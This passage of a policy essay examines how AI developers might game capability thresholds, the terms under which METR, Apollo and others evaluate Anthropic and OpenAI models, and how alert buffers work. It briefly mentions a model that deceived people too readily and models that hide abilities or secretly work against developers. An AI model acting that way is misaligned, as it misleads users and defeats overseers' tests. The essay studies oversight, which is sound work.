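The law also bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith, and it protects employees who report serious dangers. These provisions could help expose gaming, because the proof would probably be in internal documents. But the maximum fine is $1 million per violation, far less than a delayed release could cost.

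New York's similar RAISE Act will require developers to report a serious safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. Neither state requires an outside evaluation.

Federal officials have more influence over releases but disclose much less. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the strongest models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes the result as licensing in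 practice.

In early November, according to The Information, the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Secret tests are harder to game, since a developer can't tune a model to a test it has never seen. But outsiders can't tell what result would lead officials to object, or whether officials treat developers alike.

### METR inside Anthropic

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees access similar to that of its own staff. They have company equipment, a workspace and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic wants evaluators to understand its systems as well as it does, according to the company's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators, including the biosecurity group SecureBio,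 have less access and more limited rights to publish.

These terms are better than those of earlier reviews. METR (2026) checked Mythos 5.1 before release, working mainly from 212 benchmark scores, a questionnaire and an interview. It could test the model for only 10 business days, half of what the EU Code suggests for most evaluations, and Anthropic could edit the summary. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed that review but redacted nothing.

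METR's study of the pace of Anthropic's research was more thorough. From August to October, METR saw scores for unreleased models and internal training data, and interviewed researchers. But Anthropic could decline individual requests, and Brinsa reports that METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models themselves. If Anthropic's own testers had missed some of a model's abilities, METR would have had little chance of noticing.

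Redaction limited what readers could check, though METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. A committee of the British Parliament later asked for the full report. In a reply dated 4 December, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused because the information was commercially sensitive. White accepted that this makes METR's work hard for others to verify.

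The public therefore has to trust METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's. That is an improvement, since METR has less to gain from a favourable answer, but it still depends on developers for access. Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners who work inside large banks. The comparison is weak when it comes to access, because a government appoints bank examiners and a bank can't send them away.

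Anthropic says that since April 2026 its Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request outside reviews of risk reports and approve the choice of reviewers. The trust elects some of Anthropic's directors and has no financial stake in the company. Mowshowitz points out that the trust had not requested an outside review of the August report.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI followed in November with narrower agreements, described in its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months studying whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether anyone would notice. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's internal tests capture behaviour such as deception. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form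 of training that rewards good results. Goodfire will examine the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

These projects are indirectly relevant to OpenAI's thresholds for biology and cyberattacks, because a model that hides its abilities would make any capability test unreliable. None of them was designed to check whether a model has crossed those thresholds.

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms Apollo accepted. OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

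The rule on conversations with employees is stricter. If an employee told Apollo that testers had stopped early to avoid a high score, Apollo could publish this only after OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo established it independently. If OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limited Apollo's conclusions. So Apollo might learn of the kind of evidence that exposed Lehman Brothers without being able to publish it.

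Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "employee level" access in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than that. Mowshowitz agrees that the pilot does not meet the pledge but still welcomes it, because the assessors are credible and OpenAI invited them voluntarily.

### Buffers and the new line they create

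A buffer is the gap between an alert level and the higher, dangerous level of ability. It accounts for tests understating what a model can do and for the model improving before the next test. Anthropic's first framework, in 2023, used a sixfold buffer in effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for better methods.

Suppose a model becomes dangerous when a determined user could get it to complete 60 percent of a set of tasks. The developer's testers bring out only three-quarters of a model's full ability, and better tools might add 4 points to that ability before the next test (all invented figures). The developer should then set

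alert level = 0.75 × (60 − 4) = 42

| Full ability | Share that testers bring out | Measured score | Alert set at 60 | Alert set at 42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 75% | 37.5 | No alert | No alert |
| 58 | 75% | 43.5 | No alert | Alert |
| 68 | 75% | 51 | No alert | Alert |
| 68 | 60% | 40.8 | No alert | No alert |

The buffer catches the dangerous model at 68, which the developer would otherwise miss, but it also triggers an early alert for a model at 58.

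Developers then have a reason to keep their scores below the alert level. A developer whose model scores 43 could allow fewer attempts and report 41. This would do little harm, because the model's full ability is only about 57, which is below the danger level of 60. But the developer of the model at 68 could also avoid the alert by testing less thoroughly, as in the last row. For a model right at the danger level, the buffer fails if testers bring out less than 70 percent of its ability (42/60).

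Lowering the alert level would help only until developers tested even less thoroughly. A buffer between the alert level and the threshold works better if an outside group gives the same model the same tasks, with more attempts and better tools, to measure how much the developer's testers miss.

A developer's incentive to avoid an alert also depends on what the alert triggers. An alert that requires full safeguards is in effect a lower threshold. If an alert requires only closer testing, the developer has less reason to avoid it but can more easily explain it away afterwards. In 2025 Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro reached an alert level for cyberattack ability. The company judged that the model had not reached the critical level, but planned more frequent tests and faster work on safeguards.

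Anthropic's threshold for a doubled pace of AI research is also an alert level of this kind. METR calls it an "early warning threshold", so it could find that the threshold had plausibly been crossed and still agree that catastrophic risk was low. But the estimates were so close to the threshold that people argued over whether Anthropic had crossed it, although the risk is almost the same just above the threshold as just below it.

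### Whether a check has changed a decision

No developer is publicly known to have reversed a decision about a capability threshold because of an outside check. METR's 5 November finding about the early-warning threshold came closest to causing a reversal. Days later, Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 and judged that the model had not reached that threshold. White's letter says the company broadly agrees with METR's conclusions about the pace of research, but does not mention the threshold.

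Outside reviewers have had more effect on the wording of reports. METR found that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report had counted a missing survey answer as a "no", and expected the company to revise the public text. METR still agreed with the report's conclusion.

In 2025 Apollo Research advised Anthropic not to deploy an early version of Claude Opus 4, because it deceived people too readily. Anthropic released a later version after more training. Apollo's advice concerned the model's behaviour, not a capability threshold. The Commerce Department's export controls took two models off the market in June 2026, but such controls do not depend on a developer's own thresholds, so they do not show that Anthropic had misjudged one.

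The lack of reversals could mean that developers judged correctly each time, or that evaluators had too little access or power to change the developers' minds. Checks may also work before anyone sees a result, if a developer tests more carefully because it knows METR will read the evidence.

A record of each check could help tell these explanations apart. Before testing, the developer would write down which result would put the model over the threshold. It would then log its own score, the evaluator's score for the same model, the attempts and tools each used, and its decision before and after the outside review. The evaluator would add any requests the developer refused and the subject of each redaction. If evaluators got much higher scores than developers in six checks out of ten, some of them over the threshold, and no decision changed, the checks would be failing.

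Parts of such a record already exist. Before releasing GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI answered a checklist meant to show whether METR's results could be misleading, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2025). A false answer on such a checklist would be evidence of intent. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models within the same month, so one evaluator can compare them.

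An outside check needs the developer to state in advance what test result would cross the threshold, and this is the hardest part to get. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies do not yet make structured claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify, so it is premature to talk of auditing them. This objection is strong where nobody knows how to measure the danger, as with a model that might escape human control. It is weaker for Anthropic's CB-2, where the company already estimates how many days of expert work a model saves and could say in advance how many would be too many. Publishing that number would give the company a target to stay just under, so an outside evaluator would need to choose the tasks and run the test.
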